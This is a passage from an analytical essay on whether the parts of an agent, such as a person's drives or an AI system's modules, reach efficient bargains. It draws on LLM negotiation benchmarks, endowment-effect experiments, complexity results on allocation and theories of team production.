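Information affected how the players divided the gains, as it did for people. In an additional test with GPT-4.1, the red player negotiated a net 12.9 points on unequal boards when the players could see each other's position, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Knowing how much the other player depends on a deal makes it easier to demand more in return.

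The models had eight turns to negotiate a contract at no cost in points, and they accepted one 86 per cent of the time, so their poor results came more from agreeing on the wrong terms than from refusing to agree. To do well, a player has to imagine a route that only a deal makes possible, then work out who should pay for it. Wyse and colleagues ran most of the six models only once on each board. All six date from 2025, so newer models might find better deals.

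### Coding agents that share one machine

CT-Bench players meet once, but an agent's parts deal with one another repeatedly. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied five coding agents that had to share a computer over several tasks. Each agent tried to rebuild a different program from its documentation and a working copy. The agents could write notes at any time but needed the computer to run or test anything.

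Each agent usually had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task. To get time on the computer, it requested a position in the queue and a length of time, and made a bid. The agents could then message one another privately before ranking the requests, and a scheduler used their rankings to set the order.

When Kumar and colleagues counted negotiation time toward the deadlines, which they otherwise did not, some agents treated negotiation as lost time and stopped taking part. The scheduler then had to choose with too little information, and sometimes left an agent without enough time. This is direct evidence that a transaction cost can keep agents from bargaining, though it doesn't show how high the cost has to be.

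When negotiation was free, the newer and larger models did much more than bid. They gave up a good position in return for a better one later, made standing agreements to take turns, and let others go first when a deadline was close. Kumar and colleagues had not asked for these arrangements and had told the agents to treat bids as the main criterion. One agent honoured an old deal because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Smaller and older models mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

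In effect, the agents traded control over later decisions as well as credits, much as a person's drives seem to do. This required memory. Agents running GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27 per cent of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they could not. Similarly, a drive can be repaid for an earlier concession only if the person has some lasting record of it, though a habit may be enough.

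The favours sometimes stopped late in a run, when alliances broke up and the agents went back to bidding against each other. Kumar and colleagues think this may be partly because they asked agents to write a report after each task and encouraged them to drop strategies that had not worked.

Agents also ran out of credits. One agent that started with 500 more credits than the others won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third left. With five agents, an equal share of wins would be 20 per cent. A drive with a large budget could likewise get its way for a while and then have nothing left to offer when something important came up.

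When two agents make similar requests, some coalitions shut out the outsider by giving their ally the better slot. Coase's neighbours cannot do this because there are only two of them. In a person with three drives, for company, novelty and rest, the first two might agree to a run of late nights that leaves the third with too little sleep. Their deal could benefit both of them and still be inefficient for the person as a whole, unless the drive for rest can offer them something to change it.

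Kumar and colleagues show that agents will invent ways to bargain, but not whether these arrangements improve the agents' collective results. They suggest comparing missed deadlines and progress on tasks with what a central scheduler would achieve, which would be needed to show that the bargains are efficient.

### From separate bargainers to the parts of one agent

The people in Hoffman and Spitzer's laboratory had three advantages that an agent's parts may lack. They had dollars, so they could compensate each other in any amount. They spoke the same language, so one could offer $8 for number 1. And they had an outside enforcer, since the experimenters paid each person what the signed agreement required. Other experiments have more directly varied the power to commit, but CT-Bench suggests that enforcement matters, since the models broke about a third of their promises when they had no contract.

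A designer could give an artificial agent's modules a currency, a common code for offers and a program that carries out their deals. If the modules also knew one another's values, the high success rates of Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs would be a reasonable guide to how often they would reach efficient deals. Nobody supplies these things to a person's drives, so the experiments give much less reason to expect efficient deals between them, except perhaps over choices that recur often enough for each drive to return the other's concessions.

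The experiments with language models do not close this gap. The players in CT-Bench and the workers in SCARCE were separate agents with separate tasks, not components that had to act through one body. They could also describe their aims in English, which the components of a neural network generally cannot do.

A decisive test would need a composite agent whose parts have known, conflicting goals. A researcher could train two modules separately, each on its own reward, and then connect them to control one robot jointly. Hoffman and Spitzer's table could set the rewards for seven possible actions. Messages between the modules would cost nothing, and if they didn't agree, a coin flip would decide which one chooses the action.

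The researcher would measure success by the share of the surplus the two modules obtain. If A holds the entitlement, the joint reward is 11 without a deal and 14 at best, so a pair that averages 12.5 has obtained half the surplus. As a control, a single network trained on the total reward would show whether the task was too hard. The researcher would have to avoid training the two modules together on that total, because they would then share a goal and have nothing to bargain over.

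The researcher could start by providing a currency, a common code and enforcement, then remove them one at a time. If the modules still obtained nearly all of the surplus without any of the three, the claim that parts reach efficient deals by bargaining would no longer depend on an analogy with people in a laboratory. If they succeeded only with outside help, the claim would hold for agents designed to bargain, but there would be little reason to extend it to a person's drives.

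## Does it matter who holds the right at the start?

Most of Hoffman and Spitzer's pairs made the efficient choice regardless of which person was the controller, as the invariance thesis predicts, but they were bargaining over dollars. For many other things, people ask more to give up what they have than they would pay to get it, a pattern Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. If the parts of an agent behave this way too, the part that starts with the right to decide will tend to keep it, even without transaction costs.

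### Markets in tokens and mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, began with a market in tokens. In a class of 44 students at Cornell University, half owned a token each and the other half could buy one. The experimenters gave each student a form showing how much they would pay that student for a token, between $0.25 and $8.75. The students marked the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters found the price at which supply equalled demand.

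The 22 tokens should end up with the 22 students who have the highest values. On average, half of those students own a token already, so about 11 tokens should change hands. In three rounds, the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades.

The experimenters then gave every second student a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the university bookshop, and ran four markets under almost the same rules. They would carry out the trades from only one market, picked at random afterwards. This time the students had to decide for themselves what a mug was worth. Owners had no reason to like mugs more than their neighbours did, so 11 of the 22 mugs should again have changed hands. Only about two did in each market. The median owner asked for more than twice what the median buyer offered, and the gap did not shrink with practice. Across four such experiments, trades reached 91 per cent of the predicted number for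 tokens and 31 per cent for mugs, pens and binoculars.

Two later experiments added a third group, called choosers, who had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money. The table gives each group's median value for a mug.

| Experiment | Buyers | Choosers | Sellers | Trades predicted | Trades made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $2.87 | $3.12 | $7.12 | 12.5 | 3 |
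| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 | 19 | 1 |

A seller and a chooser face the same decision, since each will leave with either a mug or the money. Sellers still valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did, so a difference in wealth can't explain the gap. Choosers' valuations were much closer to buyers' than to sellers', which suggests that people were more reluctant to part with a mug than to spend money on one.

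The effect also appeared when people bargained in pairs. The winner of a simple game received a chocolate bar, and the loser received a ticket worth $3 to the loser and $5 to the winner. Of 35 pairs, 29 agreed on a price for the ticket. The same pairs then bargained over the chocolate bar, and only seven traded it, though half should have.

### What the tokens rule out

If transaction costs had prevented the students from trading mugs, they should also have prevented them from trading tokens, because the forms and trading rules were the same. The costs were also small. In some other sessions, a pair could gain only 50 cents in total from selling a ticket, and 21 of 26 pairs still made the sale. The students' values for mugs varied about as widely as the values the experimenters assigned to tokens, so many trades would have been worthwhile if ownership had made no difference.

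The students may still have faced one kind of transaction cost. They could read the value of a token on a form, but they had to work out what a mug was worth to them. Mabsout and Radmard (2020), in *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, point out that some versions of the theorem treat the effort of making a decision as a transaction cost, while others assume that people already know their preferences. A price tag doesn't remove this difficulty, because a shop price doesn't show how much a student would enjoy using the mug.

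If a person is made of parts, deciding what a mug is worth might itself involve bargaining. One part might care about morning coffee and another about having less clutter. A token worth $5 gives them nothing to disagree about, so a token market cannot measure the transaction costs of such bargaining. The token control is therefore strong evidence against explaining the mug results by the ordinary costs of trading with other people, but not against explaining them by the costs of reaching agreement within one person.

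### Whether confusion causes the gap

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged the endowment effect in papers published in 2005 and 2007. They were mainly concerned that people misunderstand how experimenters measure values. In a common procedure, people state a price, and the experimenter then draws the actual price at random. The best response is to state one's true value. Someone who would sell a mug for $4 but asks for $6 gains nothing by asking for more if the drawn price is $7, and misses a good sale if it is $5. People used to haggling may ask for $6 anyway.

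When Plott and Zeiler trained people in the procedure and let them practise for real money, the gap between what people would pay for a mug and what they would accept to give it up disappeared. In a later exchange over the result, they concluded in *The Willingness to Pay - Willingness to Accept Gap* (2011) that experimenters could make the gap for goods appear or disappear by changing how well they controlled for misunderstanding.

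The exchange began with a comment by Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), who found a significant and persistent gap in unpublished data from Plott and Zeiler's 2005 study. The data came from the practice rounds, in which people bought and sold lottery tickets. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) then repeated the experiment in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. They also found a gap for lotteries, but their gap for mugs did not disappear. It appeared even among people who had never made a plainly inferior choice in the paid practice rounds, and a second experiment with USB sticks produced the same result.

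The gap has therefore appeared every time for lotteries, but only in some versions of this experiment for mugs. Misunderstanding may widen the gap, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation if people who have shown that they understand the procedure still ask more than they would pay. The first token markets also suggest this, since students new to the rules traded tokens at sensible prices almost immediately.

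### Whether loss aversion causes it

Kahneman and colleagues attributed the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a mug gives someone enjoyment worth G dollars, and this person multiplies every loss by λ. Selling the mug means losing it, so the lowest acceptable price is λ × G. Buying one means losing money, so the highest acceptable price is G/λ. If G is $4 and λ is 1.5, the person will ask for $6 and pay at most $2.67.

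This explanation predicts that people who are more averse to losses when they gamble will have a larger gap between their selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, on 4,000 American adults in four surveys with real payments. The participants both bought and sold lottery tickets, and the researchers measured their loss aversion in three ways, including by finding how much they would risk losing for an even chance of a given gain.

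The endowment effect appeared in all four surveys and in every subgroup that Chapman and colleagues examined, but it had little connection with loss aversion. The price at which people would sell a ticket was also almost unrelated to the price at which they would buy one. Chapman and colleagues mention two other studies that did find a connection between the endowment effect and loss aversion, one with highly selected students and one with German adults, and a third, with a representative German sample, that did not.

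They also discuss theories that would fit their results better. In one, people are unsure how much money a thing is worth to them and act cautiously. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth between $3 and $6 won't pay more than $3 for it or sell it for less than $6. The gap between buying and selling prices then comes from the width of that range, and people need not dislike losses for it to appear.

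### Which claim the mugs contradict

These experiments are much stronger evidence against the invariance thesis than against the efficiency thesis. In a separate class, owners of the chocolate bars valued them at $3.98 on average, and students without one valued them at $1.25. If owning a bar really does make it worth more to someone, no trade would benefit both an owner who would need $3.98 and a partner who would pay $1.25. It would then be Pareto efficient for the bar to stay with whichever student had won it. Kahneman and colleagues did not deny that people make the trades that benefit both sides, but concluded that fewer such trades exist.

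Mabsout and Radmard compare four interpretations of the chocolate experiment, which differ in whether the theorem assumes that people are rational and whether the test is the number of trades or Pareto efficiency. They argue that the result contradicts the theorem only if the theorem does not assume rationality and the test is the number of trades. They also note that students won the chocolate bars in a game, and that people may value prizes more highly than things they receive at random. That can't explain the mug results, since students received mugs according to where they sat.

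This defence of efficiency could become a tautology, like a definition of transaction costs that covers every failure to agree. Testing the defence would require a measure of how much people value the chocolate other than their refusal to sell, such as how they feel about the decision a week later.

### Keeping what one has without a change of taste

In an experiment that Jack Knetsch published in 1989, students in one class received a mug and could exchange it for a chocolate bar, while students in another class could do the reverse. A third class chose between the two.

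| Class | Students who ended up with a mug |
|---|---|
| Started with a mug | 89% |
| Chose freely | 56% |
| Started with chocolate | 10% |

Most students kept whichever item they already had, like the pizza eater in *Why Subagents?* who keeps either pepperoni or mushroom. One explanation is that owning something changes a person's tastes. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this in effect treats the same person with different possessions as several agents. We then can't judge whether a trade has made the person better or worse off, since each of these agents would give a different answer.

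Mandler suggests instead that the person's preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Someone who neither prefers the mug to the chocolate nor values them equally has no reason to trade one for the other. On this account, keeping what one has is consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect people to stop. This might explain why the gap did not shrink when Kahneman and colleagues repeated their markets.

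Truman Bewley had already made this behaviour a principle of choice in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). He dropped the assumption of complete preferences from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added inertia, the assumption that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The veto rule has the same effect in a composite agent.

The veto rule can also produce a gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose one part of a person values a mug at $7 and another values it at $3, regardless of who owns it. The person won't sell for less than $7, because the first part vetoes any lower price, and won't pay more than $3, because the second part vetoes any higher one. These prices are close to the medians for sellers and buyers in the experiment with 77 students.

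The rule explains less about choosers, who start with neither the mug nor the money and so have no status quo to keep. They could settle on any value between $3 and $7, and their median was $3.12, near the bottom of that range. An explanation based on incomplete preferences therefore needs a further rule for such choices. *Choices without preferences* (2025) proposes a general distinction between evaluating options and carrying out a choice. People whose preferences do not settle the choice may follow a conservative policy when carrying it out, and the article argues that this explains the endowment effect better than loss aversion does.

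### How the starting state decides the evening

A person's drives toward company and rest can make them behave like the mug owners. Suppose again that the party is worth 10 to company and −6 to rest, compared with being at home, and that each drive can veto a change. At the party, company vetoes going home, and at home, rest vetoes going out, so the person stays wherever the evening starts.

However, the person doesn't always stay in the starting state. Suppose a short visit to the party is worth 5 to company and 1 to rest. A person who starts at home will make the visit, because both drives prefer it to staying in. Company will then veto going home early, and rest will veto staying late. But a person who starts out planning to stay late won't cut the evening short, because company would lose 5. The starting state therefore affects the outcome, even though the drives take every step that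 both prefer.

This person's values are the same every night, but an observer who didn't know about the drives might conclude that the person likes long parties on some nights and short visits on others.

### Telling the causes apart

The original choice between the party and home could depend on where the person starts for at least three reasons. First, the values may change with the starting state. Once the person has settled in at home, the drive for rest might value staying there at 12 instead of 6. The drive for company would offer at most 10, so the person would stay home. Second, the drives may have no way to make side payments. Third, they may have a currency, but a deal would cost 5 to reach and gain only 4.

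All three causes keep the person where the night starts, whether that is at the party or at home. An experimenter could find out which is responsible by testing two separate changes. One is to raise the party's value to company from 10 to 14, and the other is to leave it at 10 and make deals free. The table shows what a person who starts at home would do.

| Cause | The party is worth 14 to company | Deals are free |
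|---|---|---|
| Home is worth 12 to rest once the person is there | Goes out | Stays home |
| The drives have no currency | Stays home | Stays home |
| A deal costs 5 | Goes out | Goes out |

In the first row, company can offer the 12 that rest requires only if the party is worth more than that. In the second, rest vetoes going out no matter how much company would gain. In the third, the person goes out once the gain from a deal exceeds its cost. The test assumes that only one cause is present and that there are no wealth effects, since these could look like a change of taste.

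A designer could make these changes in an artificial agent with two modules and measure each module's values in both starting states. With people, it is much harder to change the transaction costs of an internal deal. The mug experiments had dollars and low transaction costs between people, so the first row seems to fit them best. But if each student was also made up of subagents, those subagents may have had no currency of their own, and the second row might apply within each owner.

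To distinguish changing tastes from incomplete preferences, an experimenter could offer people who own neither a mug nor a chocolate bar a choice between the two, adding different amounts of money to the chocolate. If their preferences are complete, the range of amounts between always taking the mug and always taking the chocolate should be narrow. If their preferences are incomplete, the range could be wide, and their choices within it might vary from one occasion to the next. Careless answers would also widen the range, so the experimenter should repeat the test with tokens, where only carelessness could widen it.

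## What does it cost to find a beneficial trade?

The drives at the party have one matter to settle and can see the deal that would settle it. An agent with many parts and many matters to settle first has to find a deal worth making. There are 3²⁰ (3,486,784,401) ways to allocate twenty indivisible items, such as free evenings or blocks of computing time, among three parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 groups of two or more, and any of these groups might have a deal that no smaller group could make.

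Computer scientists measure how hard such a search is by how fast the work grows with the number of items. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of that number, such as its square or cube, and usually stays manageable. Exponential growth multiplies the work with each extra item. For example, adding a 21st item triples the number of ways to allocate the items among three parts.

### A trade that takes three

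Suppose a person has drives for company, rest and novelty, and each controls one evening of the weekend. The table shows what each evening is worth to each drive. A drive with two evenings benefits only from the better one.

| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (holds Friday) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Rest (holds Saturday) | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Novelty (holds Sunday) | 6 | 0 | 4 |

If company and rest swap evenings, company gains 2 and rest loses 4. In each of the other two possible swaps, one drive also gains 2 and the other loses 4. A side payment can't make any of these swaps benefit both drives, because the pair loses 2 in total. Selling an evening outright can't benefit both either, because the seller loses 4 and the buyer gains at most 2.

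If company takes Saturday, rest takes Sunday and novelty takes Friday, each drive gains 2 and the total rises from 12 to 18. Drives that trade only in pairs would stay at 12, two thirds of the best total, because no trade between two of them would improve on it.

### Why the size of a deal matters

In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011), Endriss, Maudet and colleagues prove that parts cannot get stuck in this way if they can make deals of any size. In their model, agents own indivisible items, can pay one another, and accept a deal only if it leaves them better off. The work extends a result Tuomas Sandholm published in 1998 about agents that reallocate tasks.

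The proof uses the fact that, as with two parties, payments can make a deal attractive to everyone involved exactly when the deal raises the total value. Each deal therefore raises the total, and trading must eventually stop because the number of allocations is finite. It can stop only at the best total, because otherwise everyone would accept a deal that moved directly to the best allocation.

With side payments, subagents can make beneficial deals in any order and reach the highest total utility. Without them, they can reach a Pareto efficient allocation, but not necessarily the one with the highest total. Endriss and colleagues assume that a deal goes ahead whenever suitable payments exist, which excludes subagents that hold out for a larger share or hide their interest in a deal.

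Restricting the size of deals removes the guarantee. In one example, an agent holds a pair of items worth 7 to it and 8 to another agent. If it handed over just one item, it would lose 4 or 5 and the other agent would gain only 3, so the two agents will only trade both items together, for a payment between 7 and 8.

Subagents that agree in advance to consider only simple deals save effort, but they may miss the only deal that helps. For any deal, however large, that does not consist of separate deals among different agents, Endriss and colleagues construct preferences and a starting point from which that deal is the only one that helps. The result holds even if extra items never do harm, or if each agent only divides bundles into good and bad ones. One-item deals are enough when the value of each item to an agent does not depend on what else the agent has.

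### How hard it is to tell whether a better allocation exists

When 20 items are divided among three parts, there are only 40 ways to move a single item, so it is tempting to search only those moves. *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (Dunne, 2009) reprints a 2005 paper that Dunne wrote with Michael Wooldridge and Michael Laurence on whether parties can tell if that search will succeed.

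Deciding whether any allocation has a higher total value to the parties than the present one is NP-complete, even for two parties who are never worse off for having more. A proposed allocation is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Checking that an allocation is Pareto efficient is hard for a similar reason, because it means showing that no other allocation would make one party better off without making another worse off.

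The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the parties' preferences. Some items stand for statements that may be true or false, and the total rises only if one party receives a set of items whose statements solve the puzzle. So finding a better allocation is as hard as solving the puzzle. However, the gain in this construction is tiny. With 100 items, it would raise the total from 2 to 2.01.

Deciding whether a series of small beneficial deals can lead from one allocation to a given better one is also NP-hard, whatever fixed limit the parties put on the number of items per deal. They could always reach the better allocation by trading one item at a time if they accepted temporary losses, but a party that takes a loss now has to trust the other to make up for it later.

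Even if a series of small deals exists, it may be too long to carry out. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, constructs cases in which the number of deals grows exponentially with the number of items. He also shows that a group can sometimes achieve in one deal what would take exponentially many deals if each had to leave out one member. In such cases, no series of beneficial deals would achieve the same result if each had to leave out two members.

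A single planner who wanted the highest total would face much of the same difficulty, so these results do not show that an agent's parts will stay separate. Finding the best allocation is therefore mostly ordinary computation, not a transaction cost. The parts, however, can change the allocation only through deals that each of them accepts, whereas a planner can pass through a bad allocation on the way to a good one. They also have to learn one another's values, which a planner might already know.

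### How much the parts have to communicate

Finding a beneficial trade can require a lot of communication, even between parts that compute instantly and never lie. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) measure how much information parties must exchange to find the allocation with the highest total value. A part that values every combination of 20 items separately has 1,048,575 numbers to report, and with 30 items it has more than a billion.

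Nisan and Segal prove that, in the worst case, two parties who want to be certain of finding the best allocation must exchange at least as many numbers as it would take to describe one party's preferences completely.

| | Item A alone | Item B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Second part | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The total value is 10 however the parts divide these items. To be certain that a division is the best, they must rule out every other division, and they need exact figures to do so. If A were worth 3.1 to the first part instead of 3, giving A to the first part and B to the second would be better than any alternative. For any preferences the first part might have, the second could have preferences that create the same difficulty, however many items there are.

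Nisan and Segal prove that any procedure for finding the best allocation must reveal prices that would support it, in general including a separate price for each bundle and each party. This limits how far Hayek's argument applies to an agent's parts. In an economy with divisible goods and diminishing returns, one price per good is enough, and economists have proved that, under certain technical conditions, no other method needs less communication. But if the goods are indivisible and their value to the parts depends on how they are combined, the list of prices can be as long as the list of values it was meant to replace.

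Accepting less than the best total value does not always reduce how much the parts must communicate. Two parts can secure at least half of that value by giving every item to whichever part values the full set more. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half requires the parts to exchange at least 184,756 bits in the worst case with 20 items, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is only 23 kilobytes for a computer, but far too much for a person deciding how to spend the weekend. With 40 items, the minimum is about 17 gigabytes, which would be a serious burden for software too.

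### When a partial guarantee is cheap

How much the parts can gain with little communication depends on how they value combinations of items. The table summarises Nisan and Segal's results for N parts and L items.

| How the parts value items | Easy to guarantee | Hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| In any way at all | 1/N of the best total | More than 1/N, if there are many more items than parts |
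| Each extra item adds no more than it would to a smaller bundle | Half of the best total | More than 1 − 1/(2L) of it |
| As substitutes | The best total | – |
| As identical units | Almost all of the best total | Exactly the best total |

Giving everything to one part guarantees 1/N of the best total, which shrinks as the number of parts grows. Another simple procedure does better when there are many parts. Each part names the bundle with the highest ratio of value to the square root of the bundle's size. The part with the highest ratio receives its bundle and leaves, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining items. This guarantees 1/√L of the best total, where L is the number of items. For 20 parts and 20 items, that is 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the first procedure.

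In the second row, the parts can secure half of the maximum total value by taking the items in a fixed order and giving each to whichever part would gain most from it. Three parts with 20 items would have to report only 60 numbers. Guaranteeing more than 97.5 per cent would again require exponential communication, and Nisan and Segal could not determine how far above half the parts can get without it.

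Items are substitutes if a higher price for one never makes a part want less of another. When they are, suitable prices exist for individual items, and the parts can find them with a manageable amount of communication. For example, if each of the three evenings is priced at 3, the drive for company sells Friday and buys Saturday, the one for rest sells Saturday and buys Sunday, and the one for novelty sells Sunday and buys Friday. Every evening then has exactly one buyer, and no drive needs to know that the three trades form a cycle.

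Such prices can fail when items are complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than apart. Suppose the subagent for company wants both Friday and Saturday evenings for a trip with friends. The trip is worth 3, and one evening without the other is worth nothing. The subagent for rest wants one quiet evening, which is worth 2 on either night. The best plan is the trip. But rest will forgo both evenings only if each costs at least 2, and the trip then costs at least 4, which is more than company will pay.

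A special price of 2.5 for the pair would solve the problem, because company would buy it and rest would not. It is easy to see which bundle needs its own price when there are only two items, but with 20 items, any of more than a million bundles might need one. A system that priced only individual items, or that sold the whole world to one part at a time, as a Hayek machine does, would avoid this search by limiting what the parts can buy.

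### Trading without an auctioneer

Even when suitable prices exist, they still have to be found. In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) argues that the known methods of computing equilibrium prices take more than polynomial time, so it is implausible that real economies work as though an auctioneer had calculated all the prices. He contrasts this with a decentralised process in which temporary groups of agents trade among themselves, often at different prices.

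*The Complexity of Exchange*, in an earlier version (Axtell 1999), treats repeated trades between pairs as a large parallel computation that converges to a Pareto efficient allocation. Such trades cannot reach one in the example of the three evenings, because no pair has a beneficial trade to make. Convergence is more plausible for goods that the parts can divide finely. If two parts differ in how much company they would give up for a little more rest, both can gain from a small trade. Once no pair can gain this way, every part has the same relative values. If the parts also have diminishing returns and each holds some of every good, no larger group can find a beneficial trade either.

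Decentralised trade avoids the auctioneer's calculation but gives up invariance. According to Axtell, this process redistributes wealth, and its result is stable but depends on the path of trading. The result can also leave some group worse off than if its members had traded only among themselves. In a related model, Ghosal and Porter find that agents who start with identical holdings may finish with different ones. An agent whose parts trade this way could make efficient choices that depend on which parts traded first.

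### Working out what a trade is worth

All these results assume that each part knows its own values or can work them out without effort. But a drive toward company may have to imagine an evening with particular friends before it can value that evening, and a module in a robot may have to simulate a plan before it can value the plan. At one second per combination, valuing every combination of 20 items would take 12 days.

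A subagent cannot tell whether searching for a deal is worthwhile until it has done some searching. If checking a possible deal costs 0.1, and one check in 50 reveals a deal that gains 4, finding a deal costs 5 on average. The subagents would do better not to search, even though any deal they found would be worth making. The cost of signing arises only once a deal is found, but the cost of searching includes every check that found nothing. A deal they could reuse many times might still justify the search.

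The cost of working out values can also lead to bad trades. Suppose a part can buy an item for 5, and the item is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10 to it. Buying without checking gains 1 on average. Checking first and buying only if the item is worth 10 gains 2.5 on average, so checking is worth 1.5. If checking costs 2, the part will buy without checking, and half the time it will pay 5 for something worth 2. If the seller valued the item at 4, that trade reduces the joint surplus by 2.

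Prices can save some of this effort. A part that sees a price of 5 only needs to know whether the item is worth more than 5, not its exact value. If early messages show that an allocation cannot be the best one, no part has to work out its value. These shortcuts help least with complementary items, because a part that knows the value of each item separately still does not know the value of the set.

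### Whether the hard cases are common

These theorems concern worst cases, which may be rare. Nisan and Segal partly address this by proving that, for some probability distribution over the parties' values, doing better on average than selling everything to one party still takes exponential communication on average. But they constructed that distribution to be difficult, and nothing suggests that the values of a person's drives or a robot's modules are distributed that way.

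Real parts probably have simpler preferences. If 20 matters fall into ten pairs, and only the two matters in a pair affect each other's value, a part can describe its preferences with 30 numbers instead of 1,048,575. The parts can then settle each pair separately, so three parts have nine allocations to compare for each pair, or 90 in all, instead of 3.5 billion. A designer could build an artificial agent this way, and a person may do something similar out of habit by making decisions about weeknights, holidays and spending separately.

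Endriss and colleagues also point out that every beneficial deal raises the total, so the parts keep what they have gained even if they run out of time. By stopping early, they would miss a gain of half a per cent in the logic puzzle and a third of the best total in the case of the three evenings.

Subagents that stop searching early could miss nearly all the gains from trade when items are strong complements. Suppose one subagent holds 20 items worth 0.05 each to it, or 1 in total, and another values the full set at 100 but anything less at nothing. No one-item sale would benefit them both, so they would remain at 1 per cent of the best total. A single offer for the whole set would solve the problem, but only if they considered such offers. The argument that stopping early loses little is therefore reasonable for substitutes and for matters that subagents can settle separately, but unreliable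 when the value of a plan depends on having all its pieces.

### Missed trades and exploitable agents

Parts can fail to find some beneficial trades without being exploitable. As under the veto rule, they are safe from exploitation as long as they reject every deal that would harm any of them.

An outsider could still profit from the missed trades. Someone who noticed the three-way exchange of evenings could charge each drive almost 2 for arranging it, and all three would still gain a little. But finding the trade can be as hard for an outsider as for the drives.

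Failing to find beneficial trades leaves an agent poorer than it could be, but buying without checking what items are worth can make it exploitable. A seller who knows which items are worth only 2 to one of the agent's parts could offer that part only those items, at a price of 5, and make it lose 3 each time. The part could protect itself by refusing all such offers, but it would then miss the items worth 10.

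This weakens the argument that contracts will make an agent coherent. In Wentworth and Lorell's model, the group's preferences stop changing only when no beneficial contract remains. Real subagents will stop when they can no longer find one with acceptable effort, and they may have no practical way to check that none remains. They would probably act as one agent over a few familiar matters, or over matters that are substitutes or separate, and less reliably over large combinations of complementary ones. But a single planner with limited computing power would also miss good combinations, so a missed gain is not in itself evidence that an agent has subagents.

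To measure the loss caused by having separate parts, a researcher would need a composite system whose modules have known values. The researcher could let three modules trade 20 indivisible blocks of memory or machine time until they stopped, then have a computer check all 3.5 billion allocations to find the best total. The researcher would also give a single planner the modules' values and the same total computing time. If the planner reached 95 per cent of the best total and the modules reached 85 per cent, 5 points of the modules' 15-point shortfall would reflect the difficulty of the problem, and the other 10 would result from having separate parts.

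The experiment should vary both the number of items and how strongly they complement one another. CT-Bench used boards of only one size. If the gap between the planner and the modules stayed small as the number of items grew, the difficulty of finding trades would give little reason to expect an agent's parts to remain separate. If the gap widened only for complementary items, the next step would be to measure how common such items are in the system's ordinary work. For 20 items, comparing the value of each pair with the sum of its two items' values would take 190 comparisons per module, though this would miss items that become valuable only in groups of three or more.

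## What does it cost to measure each part's contribution?

Parts that find a worthwhile deal still have to work out what each contributed, and the result alone may not show this. A person who feels well the next day, for example, may not be able to tell which part was responsible. Economists have studied the same problem in teams of workers, and engineers face it when they train systems with several components.

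### Team production

When two men lift a crate onto a truck, you can't tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz called this team production in 1972 and used it to explain why firms have managers. Each man bears all the effort of lifting harder but gets only part of the benefit, so both lift less than would be best for the pair. Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms* quotes their claim that paying people by their marginal productivity costs far more when they work as a team than when their outputs are separate.

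Alchian and Demsetz suggested that one person could specialise in watching the others. This monitor would keep the residual, the income left after everyone else is paid, and so would have a reason to watch carefully. Unlike Williamson's argument for hierarchy, their argument does not depend on specific investments.

A monitor helps only if watching reveals effort. Ozdenoren and Rubanov's *Profit Sharing and Incentives* (2022) offers a model that may explain why law and consulting firms are often partnerships even though their members' efforts are hard to observe. Similarly, a controller in the brain would add little as a monitor if it could not tell a drive's contribution from good luck.

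### Why no division of the output is good enough

Moral hazard is the temptation to slack off when others cannot observe it. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team that can see only its total output cannot solve this problem by choosing how to divide that output. Border's notes on the paper, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give a short argument for this result when the sharing rule is smooth, meaning it has no jumps or kinks.

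Let x be the total output, aᵢ the effort of part i, and vᵢ(aᵢ) the part's disutility from that effort. A sharing rule pays part i an amount sᵢ(x). Budget balance requires these payments to add up to x.

1. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add as much to output as it costs: ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).
2. A part that considers only its own payoff stops where sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).
3. Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so each part must receive the whole of any extra unit of output.
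4. Budget balance makes the sᵢ′(x) add up to 1, so two parts cannot both receive the whole extra unit.

Border also proves the result for rules with jumps. Suppose one part slackens and output falls by a small amount. Since nobody can tell which part slackened, the rule has to cut every part's pay by enough to deter slackening. With n parts, total pay must fall by about n times the loss of output, but under budget balance it can fall only by the amount of the loss.

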